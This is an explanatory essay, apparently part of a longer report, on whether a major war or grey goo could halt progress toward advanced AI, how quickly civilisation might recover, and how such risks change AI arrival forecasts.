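People who say that an event "cannot be ruled out" may mean that it is possible, that no argument shows its probability is negligible, or that it is likely enough to affect people's plans. The first two can be true of an event even when the third is not.

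| Claim | War that halts AI progress | Grey goo |
|---|---|---|
| It is physically possible | Yes, the weapons exist | Probably, since no known law forbids it |
| No argument shows that its probability is negligible | True | True, though several arguments suggest it is very low |
| Its probability is high enough to matter | Yes | Not for a forecast of AI, but perhaps for somebody deciding whether to build a replicator |

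Chalmers wrote that he could not exclude global war or grey goo, but he meant only that he had no argument for ruling them out. His case for AI relies on facts about brains, evolution and software, and he explained that "considerations internal to artificial intelligence" cannot show that no disaster will come first. For example, we cannot learn from neural networks whether China will invade Taiwan or whether a tiny machine could digest wet leaves.

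He added that people might argue "on other grounds" about how likely the disasters are. Those grounds are history, politics and forecasters' judgement for war, and chemistry, biology and the incentives of people who might build replicators for grey goo. AI research is also relevant, because the sooner advanced AI arrives, the less time there is for either disaster to happen first.

### When a safety argument might be wrong

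Suppose scientists study grey goo and conclude that it has a one in a billion chance of stopping AI progress. (This figure is only an illustration.) Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why readers should not simply adopt a number like this. The scientists have worked out the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound, and it may not be. The full probability is:

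P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, grey goo has a one in a thousand chance of stopping AI progress. The first term of the formula is then about one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

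The result depends heavily on the two guesses:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

Studies of published papers give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the rate of flaws is probably higher. Another study found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were slips in rounding or copying.

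High stakes don't prevent mistakes either. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy. It released 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The paper's main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for instance by creating a black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence. An earlier collider's safety case had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the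 yearly risk that the argument allowed.

Ord and his co-authors say an argument can fail in three places: the underlying theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculations. For grey goo, the theory is mostly well-tested physics and chemistry. The models are much weaker because they describe machines that nobody has designed. For example, when Freitas estimated how much waste heat would slow the replicators, an apparent mistake made the durations he calculated almost nine times too long.

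The arguments against grey goo are plausible, but nobody has worked them out as carefully as the physicists worked out theirs, so a one in ten chance of a flaw is probably more realistic than one in a thousand. If the risk given a flaw is still one in a thousand, the total is about one in 10,000. Even a claim that grey goo is impossible, like Smalley's, would leave some risk, because the claim could be wrong.

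The formula requires a figure for the risk if the argument is flawed, and nobody knows that figure. Ord and colleagues admit to having "very little idea" of it for the collider. One in a thousand may be far too high for grey goo, since a flaw in one argument would not make somebody build a replicator. The formula is therefore better for showing that an estimate of one in a billion is overconfident than for producing a replacement.

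Uncertainty can lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. The paper's argument could be flawed too, as its authors point out. But even with a 90% chance that readers should take the scientists' figure at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

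The analysis that Mangano co-wrote gives three independent arguments that tiny black holes from a collider would not be dangerous, and all three would have to fail before anyone needed to worry. The first is that the black holes would decay. If they didn't, they would also be unable to shed their electric charge, so the Earth would stop natural ones as easily as those from a collider. If that were wrong too, the survival of very dense stars would show that no dangerous kind of black hole forms.

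There are also three arguments that grey goo won't stop AI progress: a free-living replicator may be too hard to build, few people have a reason to build one, and advanced AI will probably come first. If each argument had a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail one time in a thousand. With the same odds, the chance would be higher if one event could weaken more than one argument, as is the case here. A long ban on advanced AI, for example, would make AI less likely to come first and give engineers more time to learn how to build replicators.

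The formula matters much less for war, because the starting estimates are not tiny. It still helps answer the claim that nuclear deterrence makes a large war impossible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this claim is wrong, and a 10% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 if it is. The overall chance is then 1%, the same as the superforecasters' median in the 2024 survey.

### Does survival hide past disasters?

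Humanity has survived every war and accident so far, but Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that such a record makes the danger look smaller than it is. Anyone who studies the past belongs to a species that survived it, so nobody can find a disaster in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of possible histories that nobody could be alive to observe.

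Their example is an enormous volcanic eruption. Suppose 100 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of such an eruption over some period, and a 10% chance that their people survive one. About 50 planets have no eruption, and people survive on only five of the other 50. So 55 planets still have people, and only five of those populations, or 9%, find an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, about 5.5 times as high. Ćirković had already published the same model and figure in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

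If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* is the chance of surviving it, the true risk exceeds the apparent one by a factor of:

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. The 2010 paper concludes that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history when the event would certainly kill everyone.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that it leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides. The 5.5 is what survivors would find if the chance of an eruption were known to be 50%. Real survivors have to infer the chance from the record, and they are much more likely to exist on a safe planet than on a dangerous one.

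Extending the example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose half of all planets have a 50% chance of an eruption in each period and the other half have a 1% chance, again with a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After ten periods, people would still be alive on about 91% of the safe planets but only 0.25% of the dangerous ones. For a survivor who knew nothing else, the odds of living on a safe planet would be about 360 to 1.

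Thomas finds that the two effects cancel out. Survivors' records contain fewer eruptions than expected from the true chance, but survival is also evidence that the chance is low, so the observed frequency remains a reasonable estimate. He compares this to a man who flips a coin many times while his dog watches. The dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it stays silent. Once the man has counted the heads, the dog's silence is no further evidence about whether the coin is fair. Likewise, once people know how many eruptions there have been, the fact that none was fatal is no further evidence about how often eruptions happen.

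Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. She would have existed whatever happened here, so no part of Earth's history is hidden from her. But she and a human historian know the same facts about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate. This seems right, but as Thomas acknowledges, it depends on a contested assumption about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also argues that people estimating risks should ignore the effect, though with great uncertainty.

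The dispute makes little difference to estimates of the risk of war, because a nuclear war could halt AI progress for decades and still leave many survivors to record it. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving such a war, the formula implies that the true risk is at most about 11% higher than an estimate based on history. The 2010 paper is also mainly about natural disasters, and notes that deep history offers little evidence about dangers humans create.

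The lack of past grey goo accidents is no reassurance on either view, because nobody has built a replicator that could cause one. The dispute does affect one argument about microbes. Evolution has never produced a microbe that can eat everything, which suggests that one is very hard to make. Ćirković and his co-authors would presumably object that if one had appeared, nobody would be here to notice. If Thomas is right, its absence still counts as evidence. The known limits of microbes' diets support the same conclusion without relying on history.

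The dispute also complicates one of Ord's examples. Part of the safety case for the earlier collider was that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the stars. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) objected in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that survivors would see an intact planet however dangerous such collisions were. Ord and colleagues treat the objection as exposing a flaw that experts had missed. If Thomas is right, the objection itself was the mistake. Either way, capable people published a mistaken argument about a risk to the whole planet, which supports Ord's general point.

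### The 2008 Oxford survey

One survey asked about both war and nanotechnology. In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the median answers:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
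|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| The single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Respondents thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as an accident to cause extinction, which fits Drexler's later view that deliberate misuse is the main danger. They also seem to have thought accidents would be unusually hard to contain. Dividing the median probability of extinction by the median probability of a million deaths suggests that an accident that killed a million people would have about a 10% chance of killing everyone, compared with about 3% for nuclear wars.

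These figures are weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom call the survey informal and advise taking it "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a question blank because they thought the risk was zero. That would make the medians too high. They also warn that the way people imagine disasters can distort their guesses. The respondents were attending a conference on catastrophic risks, so they were probably more worried about them than most experts are.

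The answers don't fit together well either. The median chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons is higher than the chance from all wars combined. That could make sense if respondents expected terrorists to use the weapons, but they may have just answered each question separately.

The survey also didn't ask whether a disaster would come before advanced AI. A nanotechnology accident in 2090 would count towards the 0.5% even if advanced AI had arrived decades earlier. Not every nanotechnology accident would involve grey goo, either. So 0.5% is probably much too high an estimate of the chance that grey goo prevents advanced AI.

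### Does anything fail the test?

Almost no disaster can be ruled out completely. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't somehow destroy the world, so taking seriously every danger we can't rule out might seem to forbid everything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a version of this objection known as "Pascal's mugging": if tiny probabilities count, anyone can make any activity look unacceptable by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is also true of war, but not of grey goo.

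Ord and colleagues have a better reply to the worry that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. Nobody knows of any way this could happen, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two imaginary risks cancel out. Grey goo is different because there is a known way it could happen. A machine that can operate outdoors and copy itself might spread out of control, while deciding not to build one carries no similar danger.

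How much a very small risk matters depends on the decision. If a laboratory's plan to release a free-living replicator had a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, which is a strong reason not to do it. But a one in a million chance that grey goo stops AI progress should make almost no difference to a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. It would take about 10,000 separate dangers of that size to add up to a 1% chance.

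The best answer to the objection is that failing to rule something out is only a reason to estimate how likely it is. In his reply to critics, Chalmers similarly suggests that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, while thousands work on the internet's problems and millions on the environment. By that standard, a few specialists studying replicators would be enough for now, while the risk of a major war deserves governments' attention.

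## Would progress resume after such a disaster?

Progress toward advanced AI would very probably resume after a war, because even the worst war would leave far more survivors than humanity needs to recover. This could take a few decades if some industrial countries survived, or as long as a couple of thousand years if industry collapsed everywhere. These figures are very rough, since no past collapse has been worldwide. Full-scale grey goo would end progress for good, because it would leave nobody to rebuild.

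### Endurable and existential disasters

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts disasters by how many people they affect and how badly. He calls a disaster endurable if the people it strikes can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. An existential disaster is both global and terminal. It would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

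He thinks a conventional world war or a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be horrible, but that humanity could eventually recover from either. In 2002 he counted all-out nuclear war as an existential risk because nobody could be sure that it wouldn't kill everyone or permanently end civilisation. By 2009 he thought a war between the United States and Russia was unlikely to cause extinction.

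An endurable disaster can delay progress toward advanced AI or halt it temporarily, but not permanently. A permanent halt would count as an existential disaster even if people survived, because humanity would have lost most of its potential.

### When AI arrives and whether it arrives

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a "technological completion conjecture". Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. Neglecting a technology only postpones it, he argues, because progress in other fields keeps making it easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

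If the conjecture is true and advanced AI is possible, a disaster could prevent advanced AI only by ending development for good, through extinction or permanent stagnation. Any other disaster could change only when advanced AI arrives.

Bostrom notes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even as other research continued. For AI, the first would mean that humans lack the capacity to build it, which Chalmers doesn't count as a defeater. The second would be a motivational defeater, such as a permanent ban.

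The conjecture also sets no deadline. A halt of 2,000 years is compatible with it, but would make every current forecast of AI wrong.

### How quickly did bombed cities recover?

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities during the Second World War. They destroyed almost half the buildings in those cities and about two thirds of the productive capacity, and killed some 300,000 people. Davis and Weinstein (2001), in *Bones, Bombs and Break Points*, tested whether this permanently changed the relative sizes of Japan's cities. They followed 303 cities from 1925 to 1965 and estimated, in simplified form:

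postwar growth = (ρ − 1) × wartime growth

Growth here means the change in a city's population relative to other cities, and ρ is the fraction of the wartime loss that remained at the end of the period. If ρ were 1, the damage would be permanent. The estimate for 1960 was zero, so the typical city had fully regained its relative size within 15 years. When the two economists allowed for each city's prewar growth rate, they found that cities had regained about three quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

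Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their prewar trends, although the atomic bombs had immediately killed at least 20.8% and 8.5% of their people. Government rebuilding money made little difference. Four of the worst-hit cities grew by 55% to 96% after the war, and this money accounted for less than one percentage point of the growth in each. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that even the pattern of where people lived and worked in Hiroshima recovered within five years.

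This is good evidence that people can rebuild a ruined city quickly when the country around it still functions. It is a weak guide to a global collapse, for several reasons:

- Most of Japan's cities escaped. About 80% of those in the study were virtually untouched, and in cities with casualties an average of only 1% of residents died. Many of the people who refilled the bombed cities were returning refugees.
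- The study measures relative size. If bombing had halved the population of every city, their relative sizes would have stayed the same and the method would have detected no damage.
- Japan could get help from abroad. It received American food aid and could buy foreign fuel and machinery, which would be impossible if every industrial country had collapsed.

The reasons for the recovery are also less encouraging for chipmaking. Davis and Weinstein think cities grew back mainly because bombs don't destroy natural advantages such as a harbour or a river. Takeda and Yamagishi emphasise how people and businesses benefit from being near each other. Taiwan's chip industry depends much more on its engineers and suppliers than on its harbours, and a nuclear war could kill the engineers and destroy the suppliers.

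Politics also affects recovery. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a later study found that bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japan's had, while those in East Germany did not. The Allies had bombed both halves of the country, but East Germany had a very different government and economy after the war.

### Would enough people survive?

Hanson's *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007) explains why a collapse can do more harm than the disaster that starts it. A modern economy needs electricity, water, transport, medicine and other specialised systems at once, and a long failure of any one of them can bring down the rest. Trust can also fail. People cooperate largely because they expect to deal with each other again, so a judge who fears for his life may take a bribe he would normally refuse, and others then expect theft to go unpunished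 and stop investing.

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has studied recovery from collapse in detail, nevertheless thinks extinction is unlikely even if 99.99% of people died. That would leave about 800,000 survivors, probably in many scattered groups. In one of her examples, 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is:

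0.99^800 ≈ 1 in 3,000

The independence assumption is optimistic, because a nuclear winter would hit many groups at once. But Rodriguez estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Even the worst nuclear war described earlier would probably leave more than a billion people with food, over ten thousand times the higher figure.

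In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez estimates that humanity could recover from a 90% population loss in about 100 years at the growth rate of the 1960s, or 240 years at the rate of earlier farming societies. Hanson writes that farming populations doubled about once every thousand years, and at that rate the same recovery would take about 3,300 years. Rodriguez's figure seems closer for the first few centuries, because Hanson's is an average over thousands of years in which farmers had to clear new land and didn't know what caused disease, whereas survivors would have empty fields and would know about germs.

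*Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on newer work in population economics, warns that growth is not automatic. It draws on Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who argue that technological progress depends on population size, so a world that stayed small might never regain modern science. Low birth rates today mostly go with wealth and contraception, so birth rates would probably rise in a world of poor farmers. A more plausible worry is that they would fall again as people grew richer, leaving the population well below today's. But a smaller population might still be enough to regain modern science. The United States had fewer than 200 million people when its engineers made the first integrated circuits, though it could trade with the rest of the world.

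### Could the survivors rebuild industry?

Survivors of a collapse today would know that electricity, vaccines and computers are possible, and they would have examples to copy. Rodriguez cites about 120,000 libraries in the world. Books may rot within years in humid places but can last for centuries in dry ones, so she expects at least dozens of libraries to survive. She also found few critical skills that only a handful of people have. Even if 99% of people died, many chemists with doctorates would remain.

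Hanson is more pessimistic about books and machines, but he considers a much smaller group. A hundred people could not run a factory, so their machines would rust and most of their books would be useless. They would have to hunt and gather until they were numerous enough to farm, and then farm until they were numerous enough to support industry.

Skills can also disappear when too few people pass them on. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for centuries, even though the buildings still stood. Rodriguez found only one case in which a group wanted a technology, had evidence of how it worked and still couldn't reproduce it. Cold War spies obtained the blueprints for a missile technology, but their country could not build it. Advanced chips are even harder to reproduce, because much of what TSMC's engineers know is not in any blueprint.

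The most serious objection to the idea that progress would resume is that people have already burned much of the coal and oil that is easy to reach, so a new industrial revolution could not follow the path of the first. *What We Owe the Future* (MacAskill 2022) recommends an essay in which the science writer Lewis Dartnell concludes that rebuilding industry without fossil fuels would be difficult. Hanson thinks depleted resources would matter little, because growth rates don't seem to depend much on resources. That is weak evidence about a global collapse, because countries without coal can now import it from countries that have it, which would be impossible if the whole world had run short.

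Rodriguez's reply is more convincing for a disaster that happens soon. People have burned perhaps a tenth of the world's coal, and she says one mine in Montana has more coal near the surface than people used in the first 60 years or so of the Industrial Revolution. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood, as Brazil does on a large scale, and melt down scrap metal instead of mining ore. But recovery would be much harder if people burned the rest of the accessible coal before the collapse.

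Most people who have studied the question think recovery is likely. Bostrom finds it hard to imagine a collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, also calls a permanent collapse unlikely, in a comment on the Happier World video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* But Bostrom also notes that every past collapse has been local and other societies could carry on, so nobody has evidence of how a worldwide recovery would go.

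The time it would take depends mostly on how far society falls. *How long until recovery after collapse* (2024) divides the climb into three stages: from foraging to early farming, from there to a pre-industrial society, and from there to industry. Published estimates differ by a factor of a thousand because they start from such different points:

| Starting point | Time to recover | Source |
|---|---|---|
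| Bombed cities in a working country | 15–20 years | Davis and Weinstein |
| Worldwide collapse of industry | A couple of thousand years at the longest | Rodriguez, in Wiblin and Harris |
| About 100 people living close together | Up to 20,000 years | Hanson |

A full-scale nuclear war would probably fall between the top two rows. Some countries in the southern hemisphere would still have farms, power stations and universities, so a delay of several decades to a century or two seems a reasonable guess.

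### What if civilisation keeps collapsing?

A society that recovered could fight another nuclear war before it built advanced AI. Suppose each industrial civilisation has a chance *q* of building advanced AI before it collapses, and each collapse has a chance *e* of killing everyone. The chance that somebody eventually builds it is:

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *e*)

If each civilisation has a 50% chance of reaching advanced AI (*q*) and each collapse has a 10% chance of being fatal (*e*), the chance that AI is eventually built is about 91%. If *q* is only 10%, it is about 53%. So repeated collapse would prevent AI only if civilisations usually failed before reaching it and collapses were often fatal. The formula somewhat overestimates this chance because it keeps *q* and *e* constant, while each new civilisation would have less coal than the one before.

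Bostrom doubts that such a cycle could go on indefinitely. Whatever caused the collapses would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced society without ever killing everyone.

### What would people have to rebuild to get AI?

A society that regained the technology of 1950 would have cars, antibiotics and power stations but no way to make an AI chip. To get from subsistence to AI, people would have to rebuild roughly five things in order:

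1. Food. Specialists need farmers who grow more than they eat. According to Davis and Weinstein, about 80% of Japan's people were farmers in 1798, compared with 5% in 1998. A society like the Japan of 1798 could spare few people for chemistry, let alone chip design.
2. Power. During the war in Bosnia, people put car engines in rivers to generate electricity. That could run lights and radios, but a large fab uses as much power as a small city and needs it without interruption.
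3. Chemicals. Chipmakers need silicon with less than about one foreign atom per billion, along with very pure acids, gases and light-sensitive coatings.
4. Machine tools. A simple lathe can make the parts for a better one, so survivors could improve their tools step by step. It is a long way from there to the lenses and motors of a lithography machine.
5. Chips. American physicists built the first transistor in 1947, and Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, 75 years later.

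These steps overlap, and some depend on each other. Modern power grids and machine tools contain chips, so survivors might have to go back to older designs that work without chips.

Copying existing technology would be faster than inventing it. Samsung made its first advanced memory chips in 1983 and was among the world's leaders within a decade, but it could buy its equipment abroad. Survivors would have to make their own, and ASML needed about two decades to develop a commercial chipmaking machine that used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. However, AI doesn't strictly require EUV. Nvidia's A100, which companies used to train leading models in the early 2020s, was made using an older kind of light. Chips like that would use more electricity than EUV-made chips for the same work.

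Survivors might also inherit three things from today's AI industry:

- Research papers would tell them which methods work. Researchers spent decades on approaches that led nowhere before they found that large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data do well. Most papers exist only as computer files, though, and hard drives rarely last more than a few decades.
- Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, would save survivors from having to train it again. A model with a trillion weights can fit on one large drive, and thousands of people around the world have copies of the models that companies publish. The best models are more vulnerable, because companies keep their weights secret and store them in fewer places.
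- Chips could run those models at once. If a tenth failed each year, about 12% would still work after 20 years but only 0.5% after 50. Chips in dry storage would probably last longer.

Weights and chips are therefore most useful together and in the first few decades. Engineers could use a single working server for advice on repairing a power station or purifying silicon, which might shorten the recovery. After a few centuries, the chips would almost certainly no longer work. Engineers can already store data in quartz glass, which lasts far longer than a hard drive, but a copy of the weights in glass would be useless until somebody could build a computer to run them. According to *Irrecoverable collapse*, very few people have studied how to make such archives understandable to a society with little technology and a different language.

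If a war destroyed the chip industry but left several industrial countries intact, they could start at the machine tools or even at the chips, and much of today's AI research would still be usable. Progress would then probably halt for a few decades. After a worldwide collapse, people would have to rebuild all five, and AI would be among the last things they regained.

### Would the survivors still want AI?

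Survivors might blame technology for the disaster. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Rodriguez, brings up the novel *Dune*, in which humans win a war against thinking machines and then ban computers. Rodriguez thinks a permanent ban is very hard to imagine, because either everyone would have to agree to it for good or one group would have to control everyone else.

Japan is her main historical example. Its rulers kept out most foreign technology for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open. Japan then sent people to Europe to study its industries, and they brought machines home to take apart and copy. In a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom argues more generally that countries that stopped growing eventually faced stronger rivals who could invade them or force them to change. He adds that a single world government would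 have no such rival, so it could keep a ban in place much longer.

A ban on AI alone is more plausible than a ban on technology in general, because people could give up AI and still have tractors and antibiotics. An AI ban would also be fairly easy to enforce at first, since the world might have only one or two factories able to make advanced chips. If the war had started because one country feared another's AI, the survivors would have an obvious reason to agree to a ban.

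But survivors would also have strong reasons to want AI. A country that had lost most of its doctors and engineers would gain more from it than any country does now, and rival governments would still want it for their armies. A ban might hold for a few generations while people remembered the war. A permanent ban would probably require the kind of world government that Bostrom describes, which would be harder to establish after a collapse because survivors would be scattered and have poor communications.

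### Why grey goo is different

A war that killed 90% of humanity would leave 800 million people and most of the world's soil, forests and fish. Full-scale grey goo would leave none of these, so nobody would be there to use any libraries, coal or AI chips that survived.

Hanson suggests that a small group could survive a disaster in a well-stocked refuge, perhaps deep in a mine, and come out later to start again. This might work after a nuclear war, but not after grey goo had consumed everything they could eat or farm.

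Hanson also mentions that if humans died out, another mammal might evolve over a few million years and build a society. That society could in principle develop AI. Grey goo that consumed the whole biosphere would remove this remote possibility too.

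## How much should these disasters change forecasts of when advanced AI arrives?

If advanced AI is a year or two away, the risk of war should barely change a forecast of when it arrives, because there is little time for a war to happen first. If advanced AI is decades away, a war that halts progress still has only a few per cent chance of happening first, though a war that delays AI by a few years becomes fairly likely. New evidence about AI often changes forecasts more than the risk of war does.

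### Forecasts that leave disasters out

Many forecasts of AI assume that no disaster will interrupt progress. For their *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at a machine intelligence conference in January 2011. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The 35 respondents' median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Sandberg and Bostrom warned against relying on such a small, self-selected group, and the dates are now only of historical interest.

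The condition was worded differently in larger surveys of AI researchers. In a survey published in 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Katja Grace and her colleagues used the same wording in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This condition rules out more than global catastrophes. A war that cut off Taiwan's chips for five years might well count as a major negative disruption, and so might a ban on AI research.

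People who make forecasts together can disagree about what they are assuming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that their published materials implied they were allowing for non-technical slowdowns, while some of them were explicitly assuming there would be none. They decided in August to forecast what will happen if progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible". This excludes slowdowns from government intervention, which is their example, and would also exclude those from a war that cut off the supply of chips.

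They think a conditional forecast is more informative than one that guesses how much slowdown there will be. This seems right, since AI experts don't usually know much about the risk of war. But a forecast of when advanced AI will actually arrive has to include the risk of these disasters.

### Putting the disasters back in

If *h* is the hazard rate of some disaster, the chance that it happens within *T* years is:

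chance = 1 − e^(−*hT*)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of a very large war each year. The chance of such a war is then about 33% over 40 years but only about 2% over two years.

Most of these wars might still not cause a halt lasting decades. If one in ten did, the chance of such a halt would be about 3% over 40 years and 0.2% over two years. Both figures are slightly low, because a war that didn't halt progress could be followed by one that did. The chance is roughly 0.1% a year, within the range of the nuclear forecasts discussed earlier.

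The 2011 survey shows how this changes a whole forecast. The table assumes that AI is equally likely to arrive in any year between two of the median dates, and that a halt lasts beyond 2150:

| AI arrives by | If no catastrophe happens | With a 0.1% yearly chance of a halt | With a 1% yearly chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 9.9% | 9% |
| 2050 | 50% | 49% | 39% |
| 2150 | 90% | 85% | 57% |

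If the chance of a halt is 0.1% a year, assuming that nothing halts progress hardly changes forecasts for dates before 2050. The assumption would have mattered a great deal in 2011 to someone who put the chance at 1% a year and thought AI might take more than a century. Even in that case, the last row of the table probably overstates the effect, because progress would have time to resume before 2150 after most halts.

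A war that only delays AI needs a different correction. The average delay is the chance of the war multiplied by the length of the delay, so a 5% chance of losing three years adds about two months to the forecast.

### A forecast that included war

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put war directly into their forecast. They wrote it for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest was about AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work, and required the AI to be in use on a large scale, so their threshold is higher than advanced AI. They listed ten things that would have to happen, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

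| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
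| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their 70% chance that war won't derail AI in two steps. First, they estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because of a possible conflict over Taiwan. A group of superforecasters had put the risk of that conflict at 14% over five years, which implies about 36% over 15. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own estimates leaned towards about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but they thought AI would raise the risk, because a country whose rival was about to automate most work might attack to prevent it. Second, they gave such a war a 75% chance of delaying AI past 2042. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of derailment, which leaves the 70%.

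Their 40% includes a smaller allowance for AI than their discussion suggests. The 30% and 10% risks alone would total 40% if they never overlapped, or 30% if every global war began over Taiwan, so AI adds at most ten percentage points.

The risk of war also contributes little to their very low estimate, which would be 0.57% instead of 0.4% without the war step. For 2100, they raised the chance of avoiding derailment by war to 90%, even though a longer period leaves more time for wars, because AI could still arrive before 2100 after a halt of several decades.

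One objection is that multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps almost guarantees a small number. Even if every step had an 80% chance, the total would be only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss this objection and mention Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had imagined six hurdles and given Trump a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the sixth should be higher.

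They reply that their steps don't assume any particular route to AI, that they did allow for earlier successes, and that the same method gives 41% for 2100. The 2100 figure shows that the method can produce a high number, but not that the 2043 figures are right. If AI that learned faster than people and cost less than $25 an hour already existed, investors would have an enormous incentive to pay for robots and chip factories, and the AI could help design them. Under those conditions, a 60% chance for the robots and a 46% chance for the chip factories seem low.

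Progress since 2023 has made the estimate look worse. They rated the fall in running costs as the least likely step, based partly on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They thought there was an 80% chance that AI would need between one ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as much computing power as the brain. A language model that uses 500 billion parameters for each word fragment performs about 10¹² operations per fragment, or 10¹⁴ a second if it writes 100 fragments a second. That is about a millionth of their lower figure for the brain. Such models can't yet do everything people can, and AI that can may need more computing power, but AI already does a lot of skilled work with far less than they expected.

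They also doubted that AI would speed up its own development much before it could do nearly all human work cheaply. METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress is good evidence against this. Since 2043 is still 16 years away, their 0.4% estimate now seems far too low, even for a threshold that includes robots.

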